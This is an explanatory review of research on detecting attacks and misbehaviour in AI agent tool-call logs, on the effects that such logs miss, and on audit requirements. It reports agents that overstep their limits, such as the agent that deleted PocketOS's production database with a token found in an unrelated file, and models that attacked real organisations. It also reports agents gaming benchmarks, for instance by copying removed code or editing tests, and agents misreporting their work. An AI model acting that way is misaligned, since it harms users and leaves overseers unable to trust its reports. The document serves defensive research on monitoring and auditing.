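*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compares how much two sets of features help detect attacks. Its main dataset, RAS-Eval, covers 80 tasks, such as managing files and searching databases. It contains 605 normal sessions and 3,797 sessions in which an attacker changed tool inputs, tool outputs or both. The first set of features uses only metadata: the tool's name, a number derived from the arguments and the length of the response. The second uses sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that roughly represent the meaning of the text in the arguments and responses.

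Some models treated a session as a graph. Each call was a node, and links joined consecutive calls as well as calls where the output of one appeared to reach the arguments of the other. The simpler models received only the average and maximum of the embeddings over the whole session, which carry no information about the order of the calls. The table gives results on tasks that were not in the detectors' training data.

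| Features and model | AUC | Attacks caught | Normal sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata, graph network (GraphSAGE) | 0.640 | – | – |
| Content, graph network (GraphSAGE) | 0.917 | 77% | 11% |
| Content, neural network without a graph | 0.896 | 77% | 14% |
| Content, logistic regression | 0.917 | 87% | 13% |
| Content, random forest | 0.974 | 97% | 19% |
| Content, XGBoost | 0.975 | 93% | 7% |

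The choice of features mattered much more than the choice of model. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, beat every graph network although its input left out the order of the calls. This is consistent with the TraceAegis results, because most attacks in RAS-Eval change what passes through a tool rather than which tools the agent uses. The detector was only moderately better than chance with the metadata features, which resemble what Claude Code's basic export keeps, so default logs are likely to be a weak basis for detecting these attacks.

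Even with the full content, detectors missed some kinds of attack. In one test, the graph network caught 87% of the attacks that changed both inputs and outputs, but only 37% of the 57 that changed inputs alone. Replacing one file path with another barely changes the embedding. On ATBench, a second dataset with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the detector with the best AUC (0.784) caught 61% of attacks and flagged 21% of normal sessions.

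Zavrak also showed how much random data splits can inflate results. Researchers often assign sessions to training and test sets at random, so both sets contain the same tasks. With a random split, one graph network reached an AUC of 0.898 on metadata and 0.992 on content. Its AUC fell to 0.640 and 0.891 on new tasks, because it had partly learned which tasks the attack sessions came from.

A detector could also separate attacks from normal sessions by recognizing the model, since the normal sessions came from eight models but all the attacks targeted one, GLM-4-Flash. Zavrak found that metadata could not identify this model among the normal sessions. The embeddings might still identify it by its writing style, but there were too few normal GLM-4-Flash sessions to test this.

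### Two studies of OpenTelemetry traces

Zavrak's paper cites two earlier studies of traces in the OpenTelemetry format, reporting a false-positive rate of 66.7% for one and "up to 98% detection" for the other. The original papers include context that changes how to interpret both figures.

In the first experiment, *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, Del Rosario (2026) fine-tuned a language model with eight billion parameters. (Zavrak's comparison table wrongly lists it as XGBoost or a random forest.) The training data combined about 46,000 examples from public datasets with 35,026 synthetic traces that another language model had written from templates. Training raised the model's accuracy on a set of multiple-choice security questions from 43% to 74%.

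The model did poorly at classifying traces. The test had only 30 traces, half of them harmless, and the model could label each one benign, suspicious or malicious. It labeled 10 of the 15 harmless traces malicious (66.7%), but only 9 of the 15 malicious ones. It labeled the other 11 traces suspicious and none benign. In this small sample, a malicious label was no evidence of an attack.

The false alarms included an agent that queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report, and another that ran tests before deploying software. Del Rosario blames the training data, about 90% of which concerned attacks. Telling the model that most business workflows are harmless and giving it examples did not change any of the results.

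Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, looked for failures that produce no clear error message. They ran two systems of cooperating agents, a stock-market assistant and a research-writing assistant, and extracted 16 features from each trace, including token counts, timing and the number of steps. The XGBoost classifier was 98% accurate on the stock-market traces, where it caught 97% of the anomalies. It was 95% accurate on the research-writing traces, where the published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 6 of 49 normal traces.

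These scores depend heavily on what counted as an anomaly. Experts specified the expected path for each request. A script then labeled a trace anomalous if it departed from that path, contained an error or used any agent or tool more than once. Under the last rule, the five-call repair is an anomaly because the agent edited and tested twice. The detector's most useful features included the numbers of tool calls and steps, which rise whenever an agent repeats a call. XGBoost therefore probably learned part of the labeling rule, which a script could apply directly.

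The anomalies XGBoost missed tended to be short runs that took a wrong path without repeating anything. SVDD, a method that learns only from normal traces, also missed all 13 stock-market anomalies that XGBoost missed, so running both would not have caught them.

### Why the scores may not carry over

Artificial anomalies can contain clues that real ones would not. In TrajAD's data, a language model wrote the end of every abnormal run, so the detector may have learned to recognize that model's style. Its good results on an unseen domain don't rule this out, because the researchers made those anomalies the same way. Normal behavior is sometimes artificial too. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) needed long sessions, but runs in the benchmark it used have only three to five calls. The researchers therefore joined several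 tasks into each session and gave 12 invented users different mixtures of tasks. An "attack" could then consist of switching to another invented user's tasks partway through a session.

A detector's score can also depend on how an attack is defined. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested detectors on sessions with poisoned files. The detectors' AUC fell by 0.08 to 0.18 when the researchers also counted as attacks the sessions in which the agent loaded a poisoned file but never used it. Those sessions contain little for a detector to find, but a security team might well want to know about them.

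Detectors also tend to work poorly on traces from models they weren't trained on. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (2025) studied 1,198 traces from six models, some with a backdoor (a hidden behavior planted in an agent). Detectors were 92.7% accurate on the model they were trained on but 49.2% accurate on others, which is about chance, mainly because timing differs greatly between models. Telling the detector which model had produced each trace raised accuracy to 90.6%, but that result covers only the six models in the study.

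Changing other parts of the system can also make a detector less accurate. In one of Naagarajan and Streif's comparisons, a detector based on the text of customer-service conversations had an AUC of 0.805 when GPT-4o played the customer, but 0.547 when an open-weight model did, even though the agent was the same. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their task, found that the typical failures depended more on the tools the harness offered than on the underlying model. A company that updates its harness may therefore need a new baseline even if it keeps the same model.

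A simple count can sometimes detect failed runs with much of the accuracy of a more complex detector. In Naagarajan and Streif's main test, the number of steps alone gave an AUC of 0.716, compared with 0.787 for the model's activations. Transcript length worked for airline tasks, where failing agents ran longer, but was slightly worse than chance for retail tasks, where failing runs were a little shorter. A language model asked whether each run had succeeded labeled 99% of them failures. If the activation-based detector flagged 10% of successful runs, only a quarter of its alarms would be real when 5% of runs fail, and only 6% when 1% fail. The researchers therefore recommend using it to decide which runs people review first.

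Ordinary work that resembles an attack may be the hardest test for a detector. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector for attacks that make an agent send out information from its stored memory. The researchers first measured its false-positive rate on sessions where an attack had failed. They then ran 4,160 harmless sessions on 13 models, in which agents recalled facts such as deadlines and emailed them to colleagues. The detector flagged 41.2% of these harmless sessions. A theft involves the same operations and differs only in the recipient's address, which the detector was designed to ignore.

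Tests could deliberately include legitimate work that looks abnormal. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) does this for a simulated corporate network by adding labeled examples, such as nightly backups and emergency repairs. When the detector raises a false alarm, the researchers can see which kind of work caused it. A similar test for coding agents could include repeated repairs, legitimate edits to tests and searches of unfamiliar directories.

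### Attacks, errors and the agent's own misconduct

A detector that finds manipulated tool responses may not catch an agent that cheats on its own initiative. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies of agent logs, only nine of which were mainly about detecting anomalies. Five looked for safety risks, two for failed runs and two for both, but "safety risk" covers both attacks on agents and misconduct by agents. The table separates attacks from misconduct for the main experiments described here.

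| Study | What counted as abnormal | Where the abnormal traces came from | Normal traces flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Ruan and colleagues | Attacks and wrong matches | Crafted requests and tool responses | 3–8% with the two best models |
| Zavrak | Attacks | Existing benchmarks | 7% with XGBoost on RAS-Eval |
| Del Rosario | Attacks and breaches of regulations | 15 malicious test traces | 67% |
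| Liu, Zhang and colleagues | Errors and wasted steps | Errors inserted into successful runs | Not reported |
| Pathak and colleagues | Wrong paths, repeated calls and errors | The agents' own runs | Under 1% and about 12% |
| Naagarajan and Streif | Failed tasks | The agents' own runs | 10%, set in advance |
| Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope* | Chosen by the reviewer; mostly cheating | The agents' own runs | No verdicts, only a ranking |

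Only the last study in the table found agents cheating on their own initiative. Hodoscope, the tool it describes, compares groups of runs, such as different models on the same benchmark. A language model first summarizes each tool call without the details of the particular project. The tool then places the summaries on a map so that similar actions lie close together. For each point p on the map, it calculates how much more common actions there are in group g than in the other groups:

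Δ(p) = f_g(p) − average of f(p) over the other groups

where f is the density of a group's actions. A person then inspects actions from the areas where this difference is large.

The researchers applied Hodoscope to more than 63,000 actions from three sets of runs. One set came from Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code removed from a project. The map showed that the model MiniMax-M2.5 searched the project's history unusually often. The original code was still there, and the agent had copied it. After the benchmark's maintainers fixed this flaw, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each. In the other two sets, Hodoscope found already known kinds of cheating.

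A reviewer following Hodoscope's ranking would reach the first confirmed case after an average of 1, 4 and 3 actions in the three sets, compared with 6, 91 and 29 when choosing at random. For comparison, the researchers showed a judge model, Claude Opus 4.6, a similar search of a project's history on another benchmark. It described the search as routine and recognized the problem only after reading a report of the exploit.

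Hodoscope's ranking doesn't measure how much cheating a reviewer would miss. It also needs a suitable comparison group, because a shortcut that every group takes equally often won't stand out. Zhong and colleagues stress that many distinctive actions are legitimate differences in strategy, and they leave it to people to judge which ones are.

Other work on agents' own misconduct relies less on the call log. *hacktrace* (2026) uses a model's internal states to detect shortcuts while it writes code. In one of its environments, the agent can edit the tests, as in the three-call example above, and the researchers label whether it attempted a shortcut separately from whether the shortcut succeeded. Such a detector might catch an attempt before it produces a suspicious call, but ordinary customers of an AI company usually can't read the model's internal states.

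Large collections of real traces appeared in the second half of 2026. *AgentLogs* (2026) contains 635,886 sessions from public software projects, nearly all by GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, including runs that failed or whose work nobody accepted. *TraceDance* (2026) draws on 75,076 sessions of Claude Code and 177,481 of another agent, OpenClaw, to build tests for 28 kinds of undesirable behavior, such as claiming that code passed its tests without having run them. The tests cover only behaviors that the researchers could locate in the recorded events, so they omit misconduct that leaves no visible sign in a trace.

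These collections could help researchers measure how often a detector flags ordinary work, which most of the experiments above could not measure. Using the collections to define normal behavior is riskier, because nobody has checked every session for misconduct. Naagarajan and Streif found that their detector remained useful when about 30% of its supposedly successful runs were really failures, but in those failures the agents had given up on the task. If many agents in the training data had edited tests to make them pass, a detector could learn to treat such edits as normal.

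## Effects that do not appear in the call record

One entry in a tool-call log can stand for hundreds of events. In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) used their software to monitor the operating system while an agent downloaded and built a small C project. The software captured 521 system events, including the theft of a file prompted by a hidden instruction on a web page. A tool-call log would hold one entry for each command the agent issued.

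### Scripts and the programs they start

Suppose a JavaScript project has a script called `clean`, and an agent runs `npm run clean`. The command's text is the same whether the script deletes last week's test reports or the whole build folder. To find out which it deleted, an investigator needs the version of the script that existed when the command ran. The log won't contain that version unless the agent read or wrote the script during the run.

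*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases in which the agent ran exactly the command the user requested, but the command did more than the user had asked for. In one, a compiled deployment tool also replaced the code in a source file with a comment. In the other, a database migration also dropped three tables, which shrank the database from 32 KB to 20 KB. Claude Code's automatic approval mode let both commands proceed.

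In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 52 of them, a filter had judged a command by its text and missed its effect. Where a report gave the agent's reaction, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and one wrote "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. Because people chose which cases to publish, the reports can't show how often such damage happens.

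The call record usually omits the programs that a command such as `npm test` starts. `npm install`, for example, contacts a package registry, writes the files it receives and may run setup scripts that came with the packages. A package request that looks ordinary can also contain a hidden message.

### Effects inside a service or after the run

When an agent moves a calendar meeting to 11am, the call's arguments include the new time. The calendar service may then email every guest, including people outside the company, and the call's result might not mention those emails.

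Repeated calls are just as hard to interpret, because two identical log entries can mean one effect or two, depending on how the service handles repeats. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) took correct solutions to 48 tasks in AppWorld, a 2024 benchmark of simulated everyday apps, and repeated the last call that wrote data. The repeat added no further change that AppWorld counted in 33 tasks, but it did in the other 15. In one of these, the repeat sent the same coworker a second payment request and another notification.

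A tool call may return a successful result without having any effect. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) cites MedAgentBench, a simulated health-record system with a deliberate, documented shortcut. When an agent sends data to be stored, the harness checks the format and reports success without passing the request on.

Other effects can occur after the agent's run ends. If an agent schedules a nightly backup, the log contains the call that created the schedule, but the run may end before the first backup starts. The operating system's scheduler starts each backup, so the backup process doesn't descend from any of the agent's processes, and an investigator who traces those processes won't find it.

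### Combined effects and lost instructions

Suppose one agent renames a function while another, working in its own copy of the project, adds a call to the old name. Each agent runs the tests, and they pass. The project breaks only when someone merges the two changes, and neither log has an entry for the failure. Zheng and colleagues saw a milder case when they monitored six coding agents working together. The agents sometimes blocked one another by locking the same files, which led to many retries. An analyst reading a single agent's log would see the retries but not which agent held the file.

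An agent's context can also change without a tool call. When a conversation grows too long, many harnesses compact it, replacing the older part with a summary. If a developer has asked the agent not to edit the `legacy` folder and the summary omits this, a later edit to that folder looks like disobedience. The call record does not show that the agent no longer had the instruction. Zhong and colleagues attribute 28 of their 290 reports at least partly to instructions lost in this way, and note that a better model alone would not solve the problem.

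*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites tests in which compaction preserved only 17% of users' constraints on average. It describes a similar loss in memory consolidation, where software merges notes an agent saved across runs. For example, "the website claims refunds need no approval" might become "refunds need no approval." In the research it cites, notes lost such limits on their authority in 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system.

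### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company hosted on Railway. Car-rental firms use PocketOS's software for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. According to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was doing routine work in the staging environment, which is kept separate for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send one request to Railway's API, which took nine seconds.

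Crane and Railway published the same request. It contains the API's address, the token, the operation name `volumeDelete` and the volume's ID. It doesn't indicate that the volume held production data, that the deletion would take effect immediately or that the backups would be deleted too. An investigator could have learned from the full command line that the agent deleted a volume, but would have needed Railway's records to find out what the ID referred to.

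The two accounts differ about the backups. Crane quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and concludes that the backups were in the same volume as the data. The latest copy he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars that the rental firms had no record of, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

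Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that the old API route also deleted linked entries, which made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway keeps separate offsite copies in case of disaster, and it recovered the database, although Abdelwahab doesn't say whether it used those copies. When Crane published his account about 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. He later confirmed that Railway had recovered the data (Tom's Hardware, 2026). PocketOS therefore lost access to its recent data for a few days, not permanently as headlines about a destroyed database suggest.

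They also disagree about the token. Crane had created it to manage web domains, and he writes that Railway offered no way to restrict a token to one environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did have tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the process for creating them didn't make the choice obvious. Crane's token gave access to the whole account. A reader can't tell that level of access from the request alone either, because a token is a string of characters.

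The effect of a deletion call also depended on the route and the date. Before the incident, a volume deleted through Railway's dashboard stayed recoverable for 48 hours, whereas the API removed it immediately. A Railway employee had explained this in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) to another customer, who lost a volume on April 13. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway gave the API the same 48-hour delay. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, the user meirelon then complained that `volumeDelete` returned "true" while the volume was still there, and kept repeating the call. meirelon learned that the first deletion had worked and the volume was waiting in the queue. A `volumeDelete` call that returned "true" could therefore mean an immediate deletion in mid-April and a reversible one a few weeks later.

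When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. This explanation is consistent with the other evidence, but it is weak evidence of what the model had considered before it acted, as are the after-the-fact accounts in AISI's cheating study.

### Following a call into the operating system

Zheng and colleagues built AgentSight to connect what a model writes with what the computer then does. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs in the kernel (the core of the operating system) when chosen events occur. Some attach to the encryption library and copy the agent's traffic with the model in readable form. Others record new processes, opened files and network connections. To limit the amount of data, AgentSight keeps only events from the agent's process and its descendants.

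AgentSight then infers which model response led to which event by checking whether the process descends from the agent, whether the event came within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the response, and whether a file name, address or command from the response reappears in the event. In the test with the stolen file, this matching merged the 521 events into 37. A second language model processed these and flagged the agent's actions as not fitting its task. AgentSight slowed three coding jobs by 0.4% to 4.9%, averaging 2.9%.

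The matches are good guesses. If `npm test` runs for ten minutes, its last file write falls far outside the time window, and the file's name may never have appeared in a model response. Process ancestry still links the write to the agent, but perhaps not to the right response. The nightly backup has no link at all. Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight in case studies and do not report how often links are false or missing.

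Two tools from 2026 label files so that later effects can be traced to an agent after its run ends. One of them, *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026), marks the agent's process and passes the mark to its child processes, to files those processes write and to any program that later reads the files. In a test, an agent's script wrote a file and renamed it, and an unrelated monitoring program then read it. An ordinary application trace did not follow the file to that program. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 runs of each of its two versions on two types of computer. Because the researchers designed the script to produce this chain, the result shows that the tool works repeatably but does not measure how many unplanned chains it would find.

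*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) labels each exchange with the model separately, so an analyst can trace an event to a particular request. The researchers tested it on a malicious scheduled job that opened a network connection an hour after the agent set it up, and on an instruction that one session saved in a project file and a later session followed. AgentLoupe traced both to the exchange that started them. The researchers argue that AgentSight would miss these links because of its design, but they did not run AgentSight on these two cases.

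| Tool | What links an event to the agent | Can follow a file to an unrelated program | Slowdown in its own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | Ancestry, timing and matching text | No | 0.4–4.9% |
| Agent-Warden | A mark passed through processes and files | Yes | 0.2–3.5% |
| AgentLoupe | A label for each exchange with the model | Yes | 4.5–8.0% |

Labels can spread too far. If an agent edits a settings file that every program on the machine reads, all those programs may acquire the agent's label. Agent-Warden also marks a parent process when a marked child ends, even if the parent never used the child's output. AgentLoupe starts a new label with each independent prompt to limit this spread, but Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often AgentLoupe links unrelated events or misses real links. A label can show that a program used a file the agent wrote, but not whether the agent intended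 the result.

Another approach is to show the effects before they become final. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them and lets the agent inspect what each command changed. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the change looked to the agent like part of the task, though the user could still reject it. The system in *Shall We Approve?* runs a command in a sandbox and gives the approving model a short report of the effects. The median report was 0.9 KB, compared with 62.5 KB for the raw trace, and the sandbox added about half a second to each command it allowed.

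On the developer's machine, these tools could at most have recorded a process sending a request to Railway and receiving a reply. They could not have shown what happened to the PocketOS backups.

### Logging changes to context and memory

Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness write a record whenever it moves information between the model's context, the stored history, long-term memory and the outside world. Tool calls are one of the eight kinds of transfer they identify. Others include compaction, memory consolidation and rollback, which returns an agent to an earlier state. Each record is added to a hash chain and lists the inputs, the outputs, where the information came from and which approvals applied. For a compaction, the harness also lists the user's constraints before and after, so an auditor can tell whether the instruction about the `legacy` folder disappeared.

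Rollback can leave the least obvious of these effects. A harness may restore the files and remove the abandoned steps from the conversation, while the model's server keeps cached computations based on those steps. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which this leftover state changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. The text sent to the model no longer contained the abandoned steps, so even a full transcript would not have explained the change.

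The test of the design used 120 harmless sequences and 120 with a planted fault, divided equally among six kinds of fault. These included a lost constraint, an approval reused after a rollback and a sub-agent that exceeded its permissions. The table shows how many faults each type of record revealed and how often it identified the step that caused the fault.

| Record | Faults detected | Harmless runs flagged | Correct step identified |
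|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| OpenTelemetry's agent spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Transfer records, fixed checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records with model-based checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The OpenTelemetry records led to many false alarms because they did not preserve approvals, so permitted actions looked unauthorized. The fixed checks, which compare identifiers and hashes, missed only constraints that were lost in paraphrasing. When the researchers removed the fields linking each piece of content to its source, the full system identified the right step in only 48.3% of faulty runs.

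The 98.3% is probably optimistic for real use. The same researchers chose both the faults and the fields, and most of the faults occurred in transfers that a tool-call log was not meant to cover. The low score for tool calls is more informative because it shows how little such a log can reveal about these failures. Shah and Kathrotia say their system still needs testing with live models in production.

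The basic records averaged 524 bytes and took a median of 12.5 to 81.6 microseconds to write, with compaction the slowest. A run with a thousand transfers would produce about half a megabyte, and a million such runs a day would produce about half a terabyte. Checking whether a summary preserved a constraint requires an extra model call. Agents that work from screenshots need far more storage, from hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes per thousand transfers, because nobody can recapture a changing screen later.

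### Comparing the state before and after

Another way to find unlogged effects is to ignore the calls and compare the environment before and after a run. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, do this with copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. They save every database table before and after each task and sort the differences into three groups:

added = after − before

deleted = before − after

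modified = entries with the same ID but different contents

Each of the 224 tasks lists the changes it requires and a few fields to ignore, such as update times. The agent fails the task if it makes any other change, even if it did everything the user asked. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) applies a similar comparison to 507 business cases, where it catches duplicate records and changes to unrelated ones.

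AppWorld had already graded agents by their changes to its databases in 2024, but Abrich found gaps in its tests. In the task with the payment request, the tests confirmed that the right people had received requests and that no existing request had changed, but they did not count the new requests, so a run with a duplicate passed. Of the 15 tasks where a repeated call changed the data, the tests accepted the duplicate in six. A rule that counted the new records rejected all six duplicates and still passed the correct runs. A call log would have helped here because it would contain the extra request. Abrich planted these errors after reading the test code, so the figures don't show how often agents make them.

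A comparison also depends on saving the right state. *Returning to Development States* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers stopped an agent partway through a task and had new agents continue from what was saved. None of five attempts succeeded when only the code changes were saved, because some of the progress was in a database, but four succeeded with a snapshot of the whole machine. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a harness that read the database after the benchmark had replaced the agent's data with the reference solution, so an agent that only said goodbye would have passed.

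*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) counts unrequested changes from the calls instead. Eleven models each attempted 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, and 15.2% of the runs included a change the user hadn't authorized. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, the rate was 12.8%, or 4.1% after excluding tasks where the agent should have asked for clarification. This method works because the tools are simulated and the researchers know what each call does. It measures how often agents make calls they shouldn't, but would miss an effect like the deleted tables in the migration.

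Comparing a system's state before and after the agent acts can miss a leaked password, because reading a file doesn't change its contents. Secret leaks made up 17% of the harmful operations in Zhong and colleagues' reports. State comparison also can't detect a change that the agent made and then reversed, or easily separate the agent's changes from those of people using the same live system.

### Privacy and other organizations' systems

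Better coverage means storing more sensitive material. AgentSight copies the agent's readable traffic with the model, which may include customer data or confidential code. A log that kept the whole PocketOS command would have stored a working token for the company's Railway account. Shah and Kathrotia suggest replacing identifiers with keyed hashes and keeping full text in a restricted store. But they also want to keep any session text that enters an agent's long-term memory for as long as the memory exists. That could be far longer than the 30 days for which Anthropic kept inputs and outputs by default in 2025. Wang and colleagues list both privacy-aware auditing and tracing memory across agents as open problems.

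Operators can't see what happens inside someone else's service by adding more logging of their own. Agent-Diff has full access to its databases because they are copies, but it leaves out notifications, analytics and caching as irrelevant to its scores. A company using the real services sees only what the provider's interface returns. It can request the provider's audit log or query the service again after an important call, but the answer may be incomplete. After the deletion, the Railway dashboard made PocketOS's backups look unavailable, and more than 30 hours later Railway could not say whether it could recover the data.

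## What deployed agents record and what developers found on reading it

Companies rarely publish their agents' logs, so outsiders have to judge the logs from source code, documentation and the occasional disclosed flaw. Developers can read their own logs, and between July and October 2026 Anthropic described what it had found in hundreds of millions of stored transcripts, including attacks on real organizations that nobody had noticed for months.

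### Five conditions for an audit

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues list five conditions that they think a record must meet before an auditor can reach a verdict that would stand up to challenge. The table applies each one to the `npm test` call as it would appear in Claude Code's basic export.

| Condition | Auditor's question | `npm test` in the basic export |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The call is there, but not the command |
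| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Approvals and refusals are there, but not the developer's instruction |
| Policy checkability | Can the record settle whether the agent complied? | Yes for a rule that a person must approve shell commands, no for a rule about which files to read |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | A user and an organization, though not always the person who made the request |
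| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Depends on the store that receives the export |

Nian and colleagues measure separately whether an action appears in the record and whether the record retains enough fields to reconstruct it. A log that records a database call but not the query does well on the first measure and badly on the second, as does the `npm test` entry. They rate integrity on four levels: no protection, append-only storage, hash-chained entries and signed entries. Elastic's log file is at the lowest level while it remains on the developer's laptop.

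The researchers suggest measuring the time between a violation and its discovery, but they don't make speed one of the five conditions in their definition. An agent can therefore count as auditable even if nobody notices a violation for months. That makes sense for an accident investigator, who works after the fact, but a company that wants to stop an agent before it does harm also needs to detect violations quickly.

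### What three measurements show

The researchers support their argument with figures from three tools. The first, Agent Audit, is a static analyzer, which means it inspects code and settings without running them. It reported 617 security findings in six open-source agent projects, rated 269 critical and placed 134 in its highest confidence tier. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model.

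These figures are weak evidence about logs. Nian and colleagues describe them as security measurements, and argue that a system that fails basic security checks is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This is plausible for some flaws, such as agents being unable to verify one another's identity, which may cause a log to identify the wrong agent. But a harness can also accurately log a dangerous command that its tool should have blocked. The six projects are also not a sample of what companies use, since they include a benchmark and a 2023 simulation of characters in a small town alongside the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent. A more direct test would check which tool calls in each project produce a log entry and which fields the entry keeps.

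A more useful figure is the median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for the second tool, a checkpoint called Aegis. In the same test of 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis delayed only 1% of them by more than 23.1 milliseconds. On a machine that makes 200 calls a day, like the average one at Elastic, the delays would add up to about two seconds, which is a poor reason to do without signed, hash-chained records.

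Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set, but also raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, Elastic's 13 million calls in two months would have set off roughly 2,500 false alarms a day for people to deal with. An organization could avoid these alarms by recording calls without checking them, but it then couldn't block harmful ones. Aegis's records identify the agent that made a call and its session, but not the whole chain of people and agents who had passed the task along.

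The third tool is for systems of several agents whose logs are missing. It adds a faint statistical signal to each agent's choice of words, so someone with the right key can later work out which agent wrote which part of a text. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of tokens (the word fragments that models write) to the right agent. In a harder test with every agent identifier removed, attribution succeeded only 22% to 24% of the time, though other methods reached about 4% at most.

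The tool only partly helps establish which agent was responsible, and only if developers built the signal in beforehand. It can show which agent probably wrote a paragraph of a report, but not which agent deleted a file or whether anyone had approved the deletion. Nian and colleagues say it is no substitute for good logging.

### Little reporting of tamper evidence

Nian and colleagues compared their proposal with 11 earlier works and found that integrity was among the most neglected conditions. In their survey, Wang and colleagues also found little reporting of tamper-evident logs.

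Neither result shows how many commercial products protect their logs. Wang and colleagues found works by following citations from 15 well-known ones, and they warn that something missing from their tables may still exist. Most of the 71 works they collected are academic papers, and 26 are benchmarks or datasets, whose creators had little reason to worry about an intruder rewriting the log. A company might protect its agents' logs without publishing anything about it. The two papers show that researchers who work on tracing agents have paid much more attention to what a log contains than to whether someone could change it.

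### A file missing from Copilot's log

Even a protected log is of little use if it omits what an investigator needs. In August 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio disclosed that Microsoft 365 Copilot could read and summarize a file without the file appearing in the audit log. An investigator would have seen that an employee had used Copilot, but not that Copilot had opened, say, a confidential contract. This flaw was separate from EchoLeak and did not require an outside attacker.

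Korman reported the problem in early July, and Microsoft fixed it in mid-August. Microsoft rated the flaw important but not critical. Because customers had nothing to install, it issued no public vulnerability number and did not plan to notify them. Korman objected that companies rely on these logs for security investigations and legal compliance, and needed to know that their existing records might be incomplete.

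Korman's objection seems right, because the fix improved only later log entries. A company that later searched its spring 2025 logs for everyone who had opened a leaked document could get an incomplete list, with nothing in the log to suggest that names were missing. The US Commerce Department at least knew that its detailed mailbox records began only after the 2023 email theft.

### The legal minimum in Europe

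The European Union's AI Act requires logging in systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the systems, and monitor them once they are on the market and in use. Other articles require the companies that provide and use these systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months.

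These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 12 would cover the hiring agent in Chan and colleagues' example, but not an ordinary coding agent. The article lists the minimum contents of a log only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, and it does not mention tamper evidence. A provider could probably comply with a log at the lowest level of Nian and colleagues' integrity scale, unless regulators or technical standards require more.

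### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

In late July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the results. The tests were hacking exercises with a hidden flag, like AISI's. An outside company, Irregular, had built the environment. Anthropic stated in the prompt that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open.

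Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. The review began on July 23, and by the end of the next day Anthropic had found three incidents, the earliest from April. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and got into a database of customer information. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. An unreleased research model broke into a third organization's application, then stopped when it identified the target as real.

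Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations by the time it published its report, and neither had noticed anything. PyPI's automated security systems removed the malicious package within about an hour of its publication, which dealt with part of the problem long before anyone at Anthropic read the transcript.

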